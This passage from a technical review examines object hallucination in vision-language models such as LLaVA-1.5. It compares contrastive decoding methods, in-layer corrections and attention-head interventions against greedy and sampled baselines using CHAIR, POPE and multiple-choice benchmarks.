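| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding is best for all three models, but VCD and SID differ from it by sampling as well as subtracting. Comparing them with sampling under the constraint alone isolates the effect of the subtraction. Adding VCD's subtraction to the constraint increased hallucination in all three models. Adding SID's increased it in the two newer models and lowered it slightly in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

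Word scores in LLaVA-1.5-7B give some support to SID's better result on that model. Bendre and colleagues examined the ten highest-scoring words at each step and compared those naming objects in the image with those naming absent objects. As intended, SID raised the scores of 58.7% of the words for real objects and lowered the scores of 61.2% of the words for absent ones. None of the other eight combinations of model and method clearly did both.

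Another experiment replaced the correction with random noise of matching mean and spread, and kept the constraint. LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, it was 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID itself. The noise is small, so these captions should resemble those from the constraint alone. The control therefore gives little reason to think noise helps, but it confirms that VCD's subtraction hurts.

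VCD may do better on some newer models. *FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used greedy decoding for every method. VCD lowered CHAIR_S from 36.6% to 32.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 57.4% to 26.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but raised it from 49.8% to 58.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 29.2% to 31.4% for InternVL3-8B.

The drop for Qwen3-VL-8B is too large to dismiss, but Guo and colleagues don't report recall or caption length for this model. On the older InstructBLIP, VCD lowered CHAIR_S from 63.4% to 57.2%, but recall also fell from 73.7% to 63.5% and captions became 14% shorter. A similar loss of detail could explain some of the improvement in Qwen3-VL-8B.

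### Comparing real and absent objects directly

*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that POPE and CHAIR cannot isolate the effect of the subtraction. Answers on POPE depend on the model's bias towards "yes" or "no". In the captions that CHAIR scores, every changed word alters the text that follows, so one changed adjective can lead to a different object several sentences later.

One test uses multiple-choice questions about 2,000 COCO images. Each question lists one object that is in the image and four that are not. Two of the absent objects often appear with the objects in the image, one rarely does, and one is chosen at random. The model answers with a letter, so a uniform push towards "yes" cannot improve its score.

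For each option $w$, $\Delta_w$ is its normal score minus its degraded score. The contrastive grounding margin is the value for the real object $g$ minus the average for the set $H$ of absent ones:

$$\text{CGM} = \Delta_g - \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \Delta_h$$

If the degradation lowers the real object's score by 2.0 points and the four absent objects' scores by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the margin is 2.0 − 0.75 = 1.25. A positive margin means the subtraction favors the real object over the average absent one. Chen and colleagues compute the margin before any plausibility constraint, so the constraint cannot produce it. They also ask each question five times with the options in different positions and count it as right if at least three answers are right.

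The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B differ widely between methods:

| Method | Average margin | Questions with a positive margin | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 71.1% | – | – |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 62 | 100 |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 135 | 8 |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 255 | 15 |

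VCD fails here too. ICD makes small changes that are almost always in the right direction, while SID makes larger changes in both directions. As this difference would predict, strengthening the subtraction by raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 increased accuracy to 83.2% for ICD and 87.2% for AvisC, but lowered it to 77.2% for SID and 63.3% for VCD.

AvisC also had the largest average margin in LLaVA-1.5-13B and in both sizes of InstructBLIP. ICD was less reliable and lowered InstructBLIP-7B's accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7%.

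### What sampling may hide in the CONCOR results

Chen and colleagues sampled all answers and did not test greedy decoding, so part of the improvement could come from sharper probabilities. Suppose the real object scores 2 and the absent ones score 1, 0, 0 and 0. Greedy decoding always picks the real object, while sampling picks it 56% of the time. If a method's degraded run gives all five options the same score, subtracting it with $\alpha = 1$ doubles the differences between the scores, which raises the sampling figure to 84%.

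The margin would also be positive in this example (1.75), even though the subtraction corrected no mistaken preference. Taking the majority of five answers reduces the effect of chance but does not remove it. Comparing AvisC with greedy decoding, or with doubling the original scores, would show how much of its gain comes from correcting mistaken preferences.

Results on POPE suggest that the choice of decoding baseline matters. Chen and colleagues found that AvisC raised the share of present objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B affirmed from 74.4% with sampling to 76.0%, and lowered the share of absent objects it affirmed from 8.1% to 7.0%. But in tests by Bendre and colleagues, the same model did better than it had with AvisC on both measures using greedy decoding and no correction, affirming 76.7% of present objects and 5.7% of absent ones.

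AvisC's success does not extend to captions either. On AMBER, 48.0% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions contained a hallucination with AvisC, compared with 46.4% without it. ICD lowered the rate to 40.2% and SID to 39.0%, with slightly better coverage of the annotated objects. These comparisons also use sampling.

Chen and colleagues attribute AvisC's weak result partly to the text it produces early in a caption. When they had the uncorrected model continue captions begun with AvisC, the hallucination rate in the continuations was 23.3%, compared with 21.3% when the model continued its own beginnings.

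A related test inserted one of two invented passages after the first sentence of 120 captions. After a passage full of colors and adjectives, 31.7% of continuations contained a hallucinated object, compared with 20.0% after a neutral one. But the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated was nearly the same (24.1% and 23.7%). The model named 195 objects after the descriptive passage and 135 after the neutral one, so it had more chances to make a mistake after the descriptive passage.

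### How the two sets of results fit together

VCD fails in both the yes/no analysis and the multiple-choice test, so the critics and CONCOR agree about it. They disagree about the other methods, but Bendre and colleagues did not test AvisC.

For SID, the type of question can explain much of the difference. On POPE, SID raises the score of "yes" by 3.11 for correct answers and by 1.61 for hallucinated ones. In a yes/no question about an absent microwave, the 1.61 increase makes the wrong answer more likely. If a multiple-choice question offers both the microwave and an oven that is in the image, a similar pattern would raise the oven's score by 1.5 more than the microwave's. The same correction can therefore fail when the model judges one object at a time and help when it chooses between several.

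Captioning is closer to multiple choice in that the model picks from many nouns at each step. But the model can also stop naming objects, and each choice affects the next. This may be why SID helps LLaVA-1.5-7B somewhat in captioning, while AvisC does not.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of task, because SID and AvisC can both improve on sampling and still be no better than greedy decoding. For practical use, greedy decoding is the more demanding baseline, since it requires no second run and no change to the model.

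### Corrections inside the model

Two methods from 2026 move the correction from the final scores into the layers, and both papers compare it with greedy decoding. Jo, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, compute the output of each attention head twice. The normal output $o$ uses all tokens, and the text-only output $o_{\text{text}}$ blocks the image tokens. Their method, ACG, starts from

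$$o + \gamma\,(o - o_{\text{text}}).$$

This formula is a form of attention amplification. If a share $r$ of a head's attention goes to the image, $o$ is a mixture of an image part with weight $r$ and a text part, $o_{\text{text}}$, with weight $1-r$. The formula raises the image's weight to $(1+\gamma)r$ and leaves the relative weights of the patches unchanged. With $\gamma = 2.4$, the setting for LLaVA-1.5, an image weight of 10% becomes 34%.

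Blocking the image at one layer does not remove visual information that the text tokens collected in earlier layers, so $o_{\text{text}}$ isn't a pure prior. ACG therefore adds a step that removes the part of the correction that points in the same direction as $o_{\text{text}}$. At an object F1 of about 74, CHAIR_S was 21.0% with this step and 30.4% without it.

The size of ACG's improvement is uncertain because Jo and colleagues report two different baselines. They say they used greedy decoding throughout, yet unmodified LLaVA-1.5 has a CHAIR_I of 18.3% in their main comparison and 12.1% in a separate test with clean and noisy images. Bendre and colleagues got 17.3% with sampling and 13.9% with greedy decoding, so the 18.3% looks more like a sampled baseline.

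ACG still does well against the lower figure. With $\gamma = 1.9$, CHAIR_I was 8.6% and F1 was 79.3, compared with 77.6 for the unmodified model. Raising $\gamma$ to the recommended 2.4 lowered CHAIR_I to 4.8%, but F1 fell to 74.4. At 3.0, captions shrank to an average of 26 words and F1 fell to 51.8. On the newer LLaVA-NeXT-7B, ACG lowered CHAIR_S from 31.2% to 25.2% and raised F1 from 72.1 to 73.9.

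The correction reduced hallucination most effectively in the early layers. At $\gamma = 2.5$, correcting only the first eight of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers gave a CHAIR_I of 7.1%, compared with 10.7% for the last eight. Raising $\gamma$ to 10 in the last eight layers lowered CHAIR_I only to 8.8%.

On POPE, ACG shifts answers towards "no", the opposite direction from VCD. With ACG, LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to about 13% of absent objects on the adversarial questions, down from 31%, but also to fewer present objects, 80% instead of 89%. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.2% on this split and fell from 89.4% to 88.3% on the random split. A constant bias towards "no" might produce much of this pattern, but Jo and colleagues did not test this.

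FADE targets the language prior in the feed-forward networks, which have no direct access to the image. Guo and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how these networks affected 50 answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE. In layers 16–22, the networks shifted the logits toward the right answer by 8.4 in the 40 correct cases and away from it by 3.5 in the 10 wrong ones. Attention shifted the logits toward the right answer in both groups. Guo and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward networks are the source of the prior.

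Ten wrong answers are a small basis for that conclusion, and the measurement doesn't separate the language prior from a misreading of the image. By layer 16, a token's vector already contains visual information from earlier attention, so a feed-forward network could turn a blurry shape into "microwave" without any influence from the text. Asking the same questions without the image would help tell the two apart.

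FADE reduces the output of the feed-forward network in a single layer, without subtracting the output of a second run. The gains over greedy decoding are small. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average F1 on POPE rose from 86.0 to 86.3. Removing the feed-forward output of layer 20 entirely lowered CHAIR_S from 49.8% to 46.6%, a difference of 16 captions out of 500, but doing the same in layer 18 raised it to 54.0%. FADE also lowered CHAIR_S slightly for Qwen3-VL-8B (57.4% to 55.8%), left it unchanged for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and raised it for InternVL3-8B (29.2% to 31.0%).

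### Implications for the language prior

VCD could fail even if the language prior caused every hallucination, because a noisy image measures the prior poorly. With the noisy image, LLaVA-1.5-7B mainly misses real objects, and its internal vectors still partly reveal which objects are present. Subtracting the output of this run removes some visual evidence and adds a bias towards "yes". A run without any image would measure the prior more directly, but NoLan, which uses one, reported its gains over a sampled baseline.

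Yin and colleagues go further and argue that the assumption behind these methods is wrong. In their example, LLaVA-1.5-7B counted too many uncut fruits in a picture. It answered four for the clean picture and three, two and zero as they added noise, and VCD left the wrong answer of four unchanged. They infer that the model had failed to connect the word "uncut" to the picture. This looks like a misreading of the picture, which the subtraction cannot be expected to fix, but one example is little evidence of how common such errors are.

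The critique undermines one argument for the language-prior explanation. A constant, a biased prompt and the plausibility constraint raise POPE scores by amounts similar to contrastive decoding, without targeting the prior. The gains from contrastive decoding are therefore not evidence that the prior caused the errors.

Evidence for the language prior also comes from work that does not depend on contrastive decoding, including the text inertia test and Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments with pictures that contradict what a model would predict.

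## Do particular attention heads cause hallucination?

Some attention heads contribute to object hallucination. When researchers cut the attention to text in 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads, its CHAIR_S fell from 51.8% to 29.6%. It is less clear why these heads matter. They attend mostly to text, but so do some heads that have no effect on hallucination, and different methods of choosing heads select them from different layers.

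A layer's average can hide such heads. If one of a layer's 32 heads lowers its attention to the image from 60% to 20%, the average falls by only 1.25 percentage points. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* describes some heads in LLaVA-1.5 that attend precisely to objects and others that spread their attention almost evenly over the image. According to *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025), few heads in this model attend strongly to the image, while many attend mainly to the system prompt. A few heads might therefore supply most of the visual evidence while others continue the text.

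### Removing one head at a time

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested every head in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They had the model describe 1,500 COCO images and used the labels to sort the object words into real and hallucinated ones. The test of a single head has three steps:

1. The model processes the image and its own description up to an object word, and the researchers record the probability of that word.
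2. They set the head's output to zero, leave the model's weights and input unchanged, and record the probability again.
3. They average the drop over all hallucinated words and subtract the average drop over all real ones.

If $\Delta P_h$ is the drop in a word's probability when head $h$ is missing, the head's score is

$$I_h = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{hallucinated}}(\Delta P_h) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{real}}(\Delta P_h).$$

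Suppose removing a head lowers the probability of the hallucinated object "microwave" from 40% to 37%, and that of the real object "refrigerator" from 80% to 79%. The head's score is the difference between the two drops, 2 percentage points. Because the preceding text stays the same, the drops can't come from a description that developed differently, as they could in the masking and zeroing experiments.

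The subtraction is necessary because some heads support every word, hallucinated or not. When Yang and colleagues chose 20 heads by their effect on hallucinated words alone, the same correction lowered CHAIR_S only to 41.8%.

Differences in word probability could still distort the scores. If removing a head lowers a word's log-odds by 0.2, a word at 50% falls to 45%, but a word at 95% falls only to 94%. If hallucinated words have lower probabilities than real ones, a head that supports both equally would get a positive score. Comparing real and hallucinated words of equal probability would rule this out.

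Any single head has a small effect. In Yang and colleagues' plots, nearly all scores lie within about 0.6 percentage points of zero. But the ranking of heads is stable. Scores from 500 images had a rank correlation of 0.93 with scores from 1,000, and replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero gave nearly the same order (0.96).

The 20 highest-scoring heads, which Yang and colleagues call hallucination heads, are mostly in the middle and deeper layers. So are the 20 lowest-scoring heads, which favor real objects. A head's depth therefore doesn't show which kind it is.

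Yang and colleagues also removed whole modules. On average, removing a layer's attention lowered the probability of hallucinated words 3.5 times as much as removing its feed-forward network. This seems to conflict with FADE, which identifies the feed-forward networks as the source of the language prior. But the comparison covers only hallucinated words, and attention may matter more for all words.

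### Cutting attention to text

The hallucination heads give 4.75 times as much attention to text as to the image, compared with 1.35 times for the 20 lowest-scoring heads. "Text" here means the user's question and the description generated so far. Yang and colleagues exclude the system prompt because it contains attention sinks.

They then scaled down the attention weights of text tokens in the hallucination heads, which reduced hallucination much more than doing the same in random heads. Scaling up the weights of image tokens in the same heads by as much as 3.5 times had no effect.

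This result fits the neglect view in that the text content in these heads helps to produce hallucinated words, but contradicts it in that more attention to the image in the same heads doesn't prevent them. Zeroing a hallucination head's attention to text removes 83% of its combined attention to text and image, which nearly switches the head off. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model used the image more.

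The experiment may also help explain why PAI works. PAI acts before the softmax, so it also reduces the text weights, whereas Yang and colleagues multiplied the image weights directly and left the text weights unchanged.

Zeroing text attention at every step made the descriptions less similar to human captions, so Yang and colleagues do it only at steps where a hallucination head gives more than 40% of its attention to text. With captions of up to 128 tokens, this lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S from 51.8% to 29.6%. In MiniGPT-4, where they changed 10 heads, it fell from 40.6% to 35.2%.

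They also retrained 30 hallucination heads and the output layer for 200 steps, with a penalty on attention to text. This lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S to 35.0%. Retraining 30 random heads raised it to 54.4%, which is good evidence that the choice of heads matters.

### Attention patterns inherited from the language model

The hallucination heads may still behave as they did in Vicuna-7B, the text-only model underlying LLaVA-1.5-7B. Yang and colleagues gave both models the same question and description, replacing the image with a placeholder for Vicuna. They compared how each head distributes attention among the words of the description. The cosine similarity between the two models was 0.84 for the top hallucination head (1 means identical patterns) and 0.63 for the lowest-ranked head. In MiniGPT-4, the corresponding figures were 0.93 and 0.59.

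They also repeated LLaVA's instruction tuning and tracked how the heads changed. Attention in the top three hallucination heads changed more slowly than in the three lowest-ranked heads. Training on images seems to have left the hallucination heads largely unchanged.

These comparisons are associations. A head that rarely attends to the image is likely to change little when a model learns to use images, whether or not it contributes to hallucination. Inherited heads can also be useful. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) uses them to keep models closer to the context they are given.

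### Attention imbalance

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, claim a "strong causal correlation" between unbalanced attention and hallucination. They define two kinds of imbalance. The first, between modalities, is the total attention to text divided by the total attention to the image. The second, between tokens, compares the share of attention a token $j$ receives with the share of information it provides about the next word:

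$$\text{TAI}_j = \frac{A_j / \sum_k A_k}{I_j / \sum_k I_k}$$

Here $A_j$ is the attention that token $j$ receives, and $I_j$ is how much that token helps predict the next word, given the other tokens. A token that gets 20% of the attention but provides 2% of the information has a value of 10.

Sun and colleagues removed heads one at a time, as Yang and colleagues had done, but divided each head's score by the spread of its effects, which favors heads with consistent effects. The 20 most influential heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image. The ratio was 2.4 for the average head and 1.5 for the 20 least influential. The attention patterns of the most influential heads were also closer to Vicuna's (similarity 0.81 versus 0.69). These results agree well with those of Yang and colleagues.

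The evidence for imbalance between tokens is that hallucinated words tend to appear within 15 tokens of a token with an unusually high value. In one example, a line break with a value of 98 is followed by a hallucinated car. Fifteen tokens is about the length of a sentence, so many real objects probably appear within the same distance, but Sun and colleagues don't report how often they do.

The causal claim therefore rests only partly on intervention. Removing a head shows that it affects hallucinated words. But Sun and colleagues observed the imbalance in heads they had already selected, and another property of those heads could be responsible. Yang and colleagues name a counterexample, head 4 in layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which attends heavily to text but has no influence on hallucination. They suggest that such heads keep the text fluent, and they call heavy attention to text a symptom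 of hallucination heads, not a criterion for finding them.

Rebalancing the attention tests this more directly. In the 20 most influential heads, Sun and colleagues multiply text weights by 0.1 and image weights by 3.5 whenever attention to text exceeds a threshold. A second step evens out the attention between tokens. The table shows CHAIR_S, in percent, for captions of up to 256 tokens.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Yang and colleagues' method | Rebalancing |
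|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 21.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 54.7 | 36.0 | 30.1 |
| Shikra | 55.4 | 36.9 | 30.3 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from rebalancing attention between text and image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, rebalancing alone lowered CHAIR_S to 32.1%, while evening out attention between tokens lowered it only to 48.6%, which is weak support for the idea that over-attended tokens cause hallucination. Rebalancing changes text and image weights together, so the result doesn't show which change matters, and Sun and colleagues report no comparison with random heads. The gain is also much smaller when captions stop at 64 tokens (20.8% to 14.8%), as it was for PAI.

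### Heads that detach from the image at decisive steps

Yu's group, which also developed Owl, attributes hallucination to "risky" heads, which shift attention away from the image when the model is about to write a content word. In *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated samples from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Attention to the image, averaged over all heads and layers, largely overlapped between the two sets, so they reject the idea that hallucination comes from too little attention to the image overall.

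They look for these heads at the last token of the prompt and at the most recently generated token. A head's risk score is

$$S = m_{\text{sys}} \times H_{\text{vis}},$$

where $m_{\text{sys}}$ is its attention to the system prompt and $H_{\text{vis}}$ is the entropy of its attention within the image, which is high when that attention is scattered. A head that gives the system prompt 60% of its attention, with an entropy of 5, scores 3.0. A head with 10% and the same entropy scores 0.5.

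This score is observational, unlike the scores from head removal. Yu and colleagues treat the system prompt as the main source of the language prior, but it also contains attention sinks, so many "risky" heads may have little effect on the output.

Yu and colleagues' detection results also leave the role of scattered attention uncertain. A weighted sum of all heads' attention to the system prompt separated hallucinated from faithful samples with an AUROC of 82.3%. The combined risk score, using the 32 most informative heads, reached 81.8%. Both figures are probably too high, because the weights were chosen using the same samples.

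To disable a head, they subtract a large constant from its attention scores, which works because computers round large numbers. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so in exact arithmetic the subtraction would change nothing. In a common 16-bit format, however, subtracting 1,000 from scores of 2.0 and 1.8 gives −998 in both cases, which erases the difference between them. A score of 6 becomes −994 and remains clearly higher. The strength of the intervention therefore depends on the number format.

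The method, Fox, does this to 45% of the heads in each of layers 2–13 of LLaVA-1.5, or about 180 heads. It then adds the resulting word scores to the normal ones. When the normal and altered runs agree, the altered scores count double, which roughly triples the gaps between word scores and makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. On POPE, Fox raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 81.5% with sampling to 86.0%, but greedy decoding without Fox reached 84.8%.

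The captioning results are stronger evidence. Fox lowered CHAIR_S from 50.9% to 42.6%, and sharper probabilities can't explain the drop because all decoding was greedy. Choosing heads by risk score also worked better than choosing them at random, though Yu and colleagues made this comparison only on POPE.

### Strengthening heads that respond to the image

Another approach is to find the heads that use the image and strengthen them. He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, remove the image and measure how much each head's output changes. Only a few heads change much. One advantage over measuring attention weights is that a head attending to an empty sink in the image will hardly change. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) likewise warns that selecting heads by their raw attention to the image picks the wrong ones,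 since some of that attention goes to inert image tokens.

In LLaVA-1.5, He and colleagues doubled the output of half of the heads in the second layer and in each of the last 14 layers, or 240 heads in total. When they chose the heads separately for each input, CHAIR_S fell from 49.7% to 33.3%. When they used a fixed set chosen from a single sample, it fell only to 44.7%. On LLaVA-NeXT, the fixed set did worse than greedy decoding.

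### Which layers the heads are in

The four studies change different heads in LLaVA-1.5. Their caption lengths and other settings differ, so the scores in the last column can be compared only within a row.

| Study | How it chooses heads | Heads changed | Layers | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Effect of removing the head | 20 | Middle and deeper | 51.8 → 29.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | Effect of removing the head | 20 | Middle and upper, most in the middle | 51.8 → 28.8 |
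| Yu and colleagues | Attention to system prompt, scattered image attention | about 180 | 2–13 | 50.9 → 42.6 |
| He and colleagues | Change in output without the image | 240 | 2 and the last 14 | 49.7 → 33.3 |

The two studies that remove heads agree, which is expected because their tests are so similar. Yu and colleagues found that scattered attention predicts hallucination best in deeper layers, but that intervening in those layers helped less than intervening in layers 2–13. The heads that best predict hallucination may therefore be responding to a problem that arose earlier.

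Late heads can affect hallucination even if attention to the image matters little in those layers. Jiang and colleagues found no benefit from amplifying attention to the image in layers 19–31, but cutting attention to text in middle and deeper heads clearly helped. The result from He and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this idea, because they strengthen image-sensitive heads mainly in the last 14 layers. But doubling a head's output also doubles what it takes from the text, and their change to the second layer may account for part of the gain. Testing the changes to the second layer and the last 14 layers separately would show how much each contributes.

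The layers involved also vary by model and task. Yang and colleagues place MiniGPT-4's hallucination heads in the second half of the network, while Yu and colleagues intervene in layers 4–10 of InstructBLIP and 3–10 of Shikra. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) examined nine models and found that the location of heads specialized in visual tokens depends on the model and its training. For errors caused by misleading prompts, *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the most influential head in the first layer of Qwen-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro.

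Larger models seem to depend less on a few heads. Yang and colleagues found 42 heads with at least a quarter of the top head's score in LLaVA-7B, 37 in the 13B version and 10 in the 34B version. The count could fall just because the top head is more extreme in larger models, but intervening also helps less in them. Sun and colleagues lowered CHAIR_S by 23 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 15 in the 13B version and only 2.5 in LLaVA-NeXT-34B, which hallucinated much less to begin with.

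### Other data, other heads and real objects

A set of heads chosen on one dataset may not suit another. Yang and colleagues chose theirs on COCO, where their method reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S by 43%. On Nocaps images of objects that COCO does not cover, the reduction was 18% (43.2% to 35.6%). *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) finds that more attention to the image goes with more hallucination in some heads and less in others, and that the direction reverses between 9,000 POPE questions and 500 COCO images. *Intervene-All-Paths* similarly finds that models use different routes through the network for different question and answer formats.

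A threshold on attention to text may not carry over between models either. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen and Intern models attend more to text, and Gemma models more to the image. A single head can also mix visual and textual functions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* splits each head into a visual and a textual part and shows that the text can determine the next word even when the head attends to the image.

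Other heads can also compensate for a missing one. If two heads both promote "microwave" and either is enough, removing them one at a time has no effect, and the test misses both. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* notes that other heads may change their attention after a removal, possibly towards the image. Adding up the separate scores of 20 heads therefore can't predict the effect of disabling them together.

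It is often unknown whether these methods also make models mention fewer real objects. Yang and colleagues do not report recall for their method. In their human evaluation, it improved the hallucination score from 3.25 to 3.87 out of 5 but lowered the score for fluency and detail from 3.99 to 3.85. Results on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, conflict. Yang and colleagues found that their method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 31.4 to 34.3, but when Sun and colleagues ran it, the score fell from 27.6 to 23.5.

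Sun and colleagues' own method does better in this respect. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's object F1 from 83 to 86, which implies that recall stayed at about 80%. Their F1 for the unmodified model is well above the 76 or 77 in other studies, so they may count objects differently.

For newer models, they report only CHAIR. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 38.0% to 29.3%, but CHAIR_I fell only from 9.4% to 8.8%. The share of captions with a hallucinated object dropped by almost a quarter, while each object the model mentioned was nearly as likely to be hallucinated as before. Captions that name fewer objects would produce this pattern. In DeepSeek-VL2-4.5B, both scores fell by about 40%, which naming fewer objects would not explain as easily.
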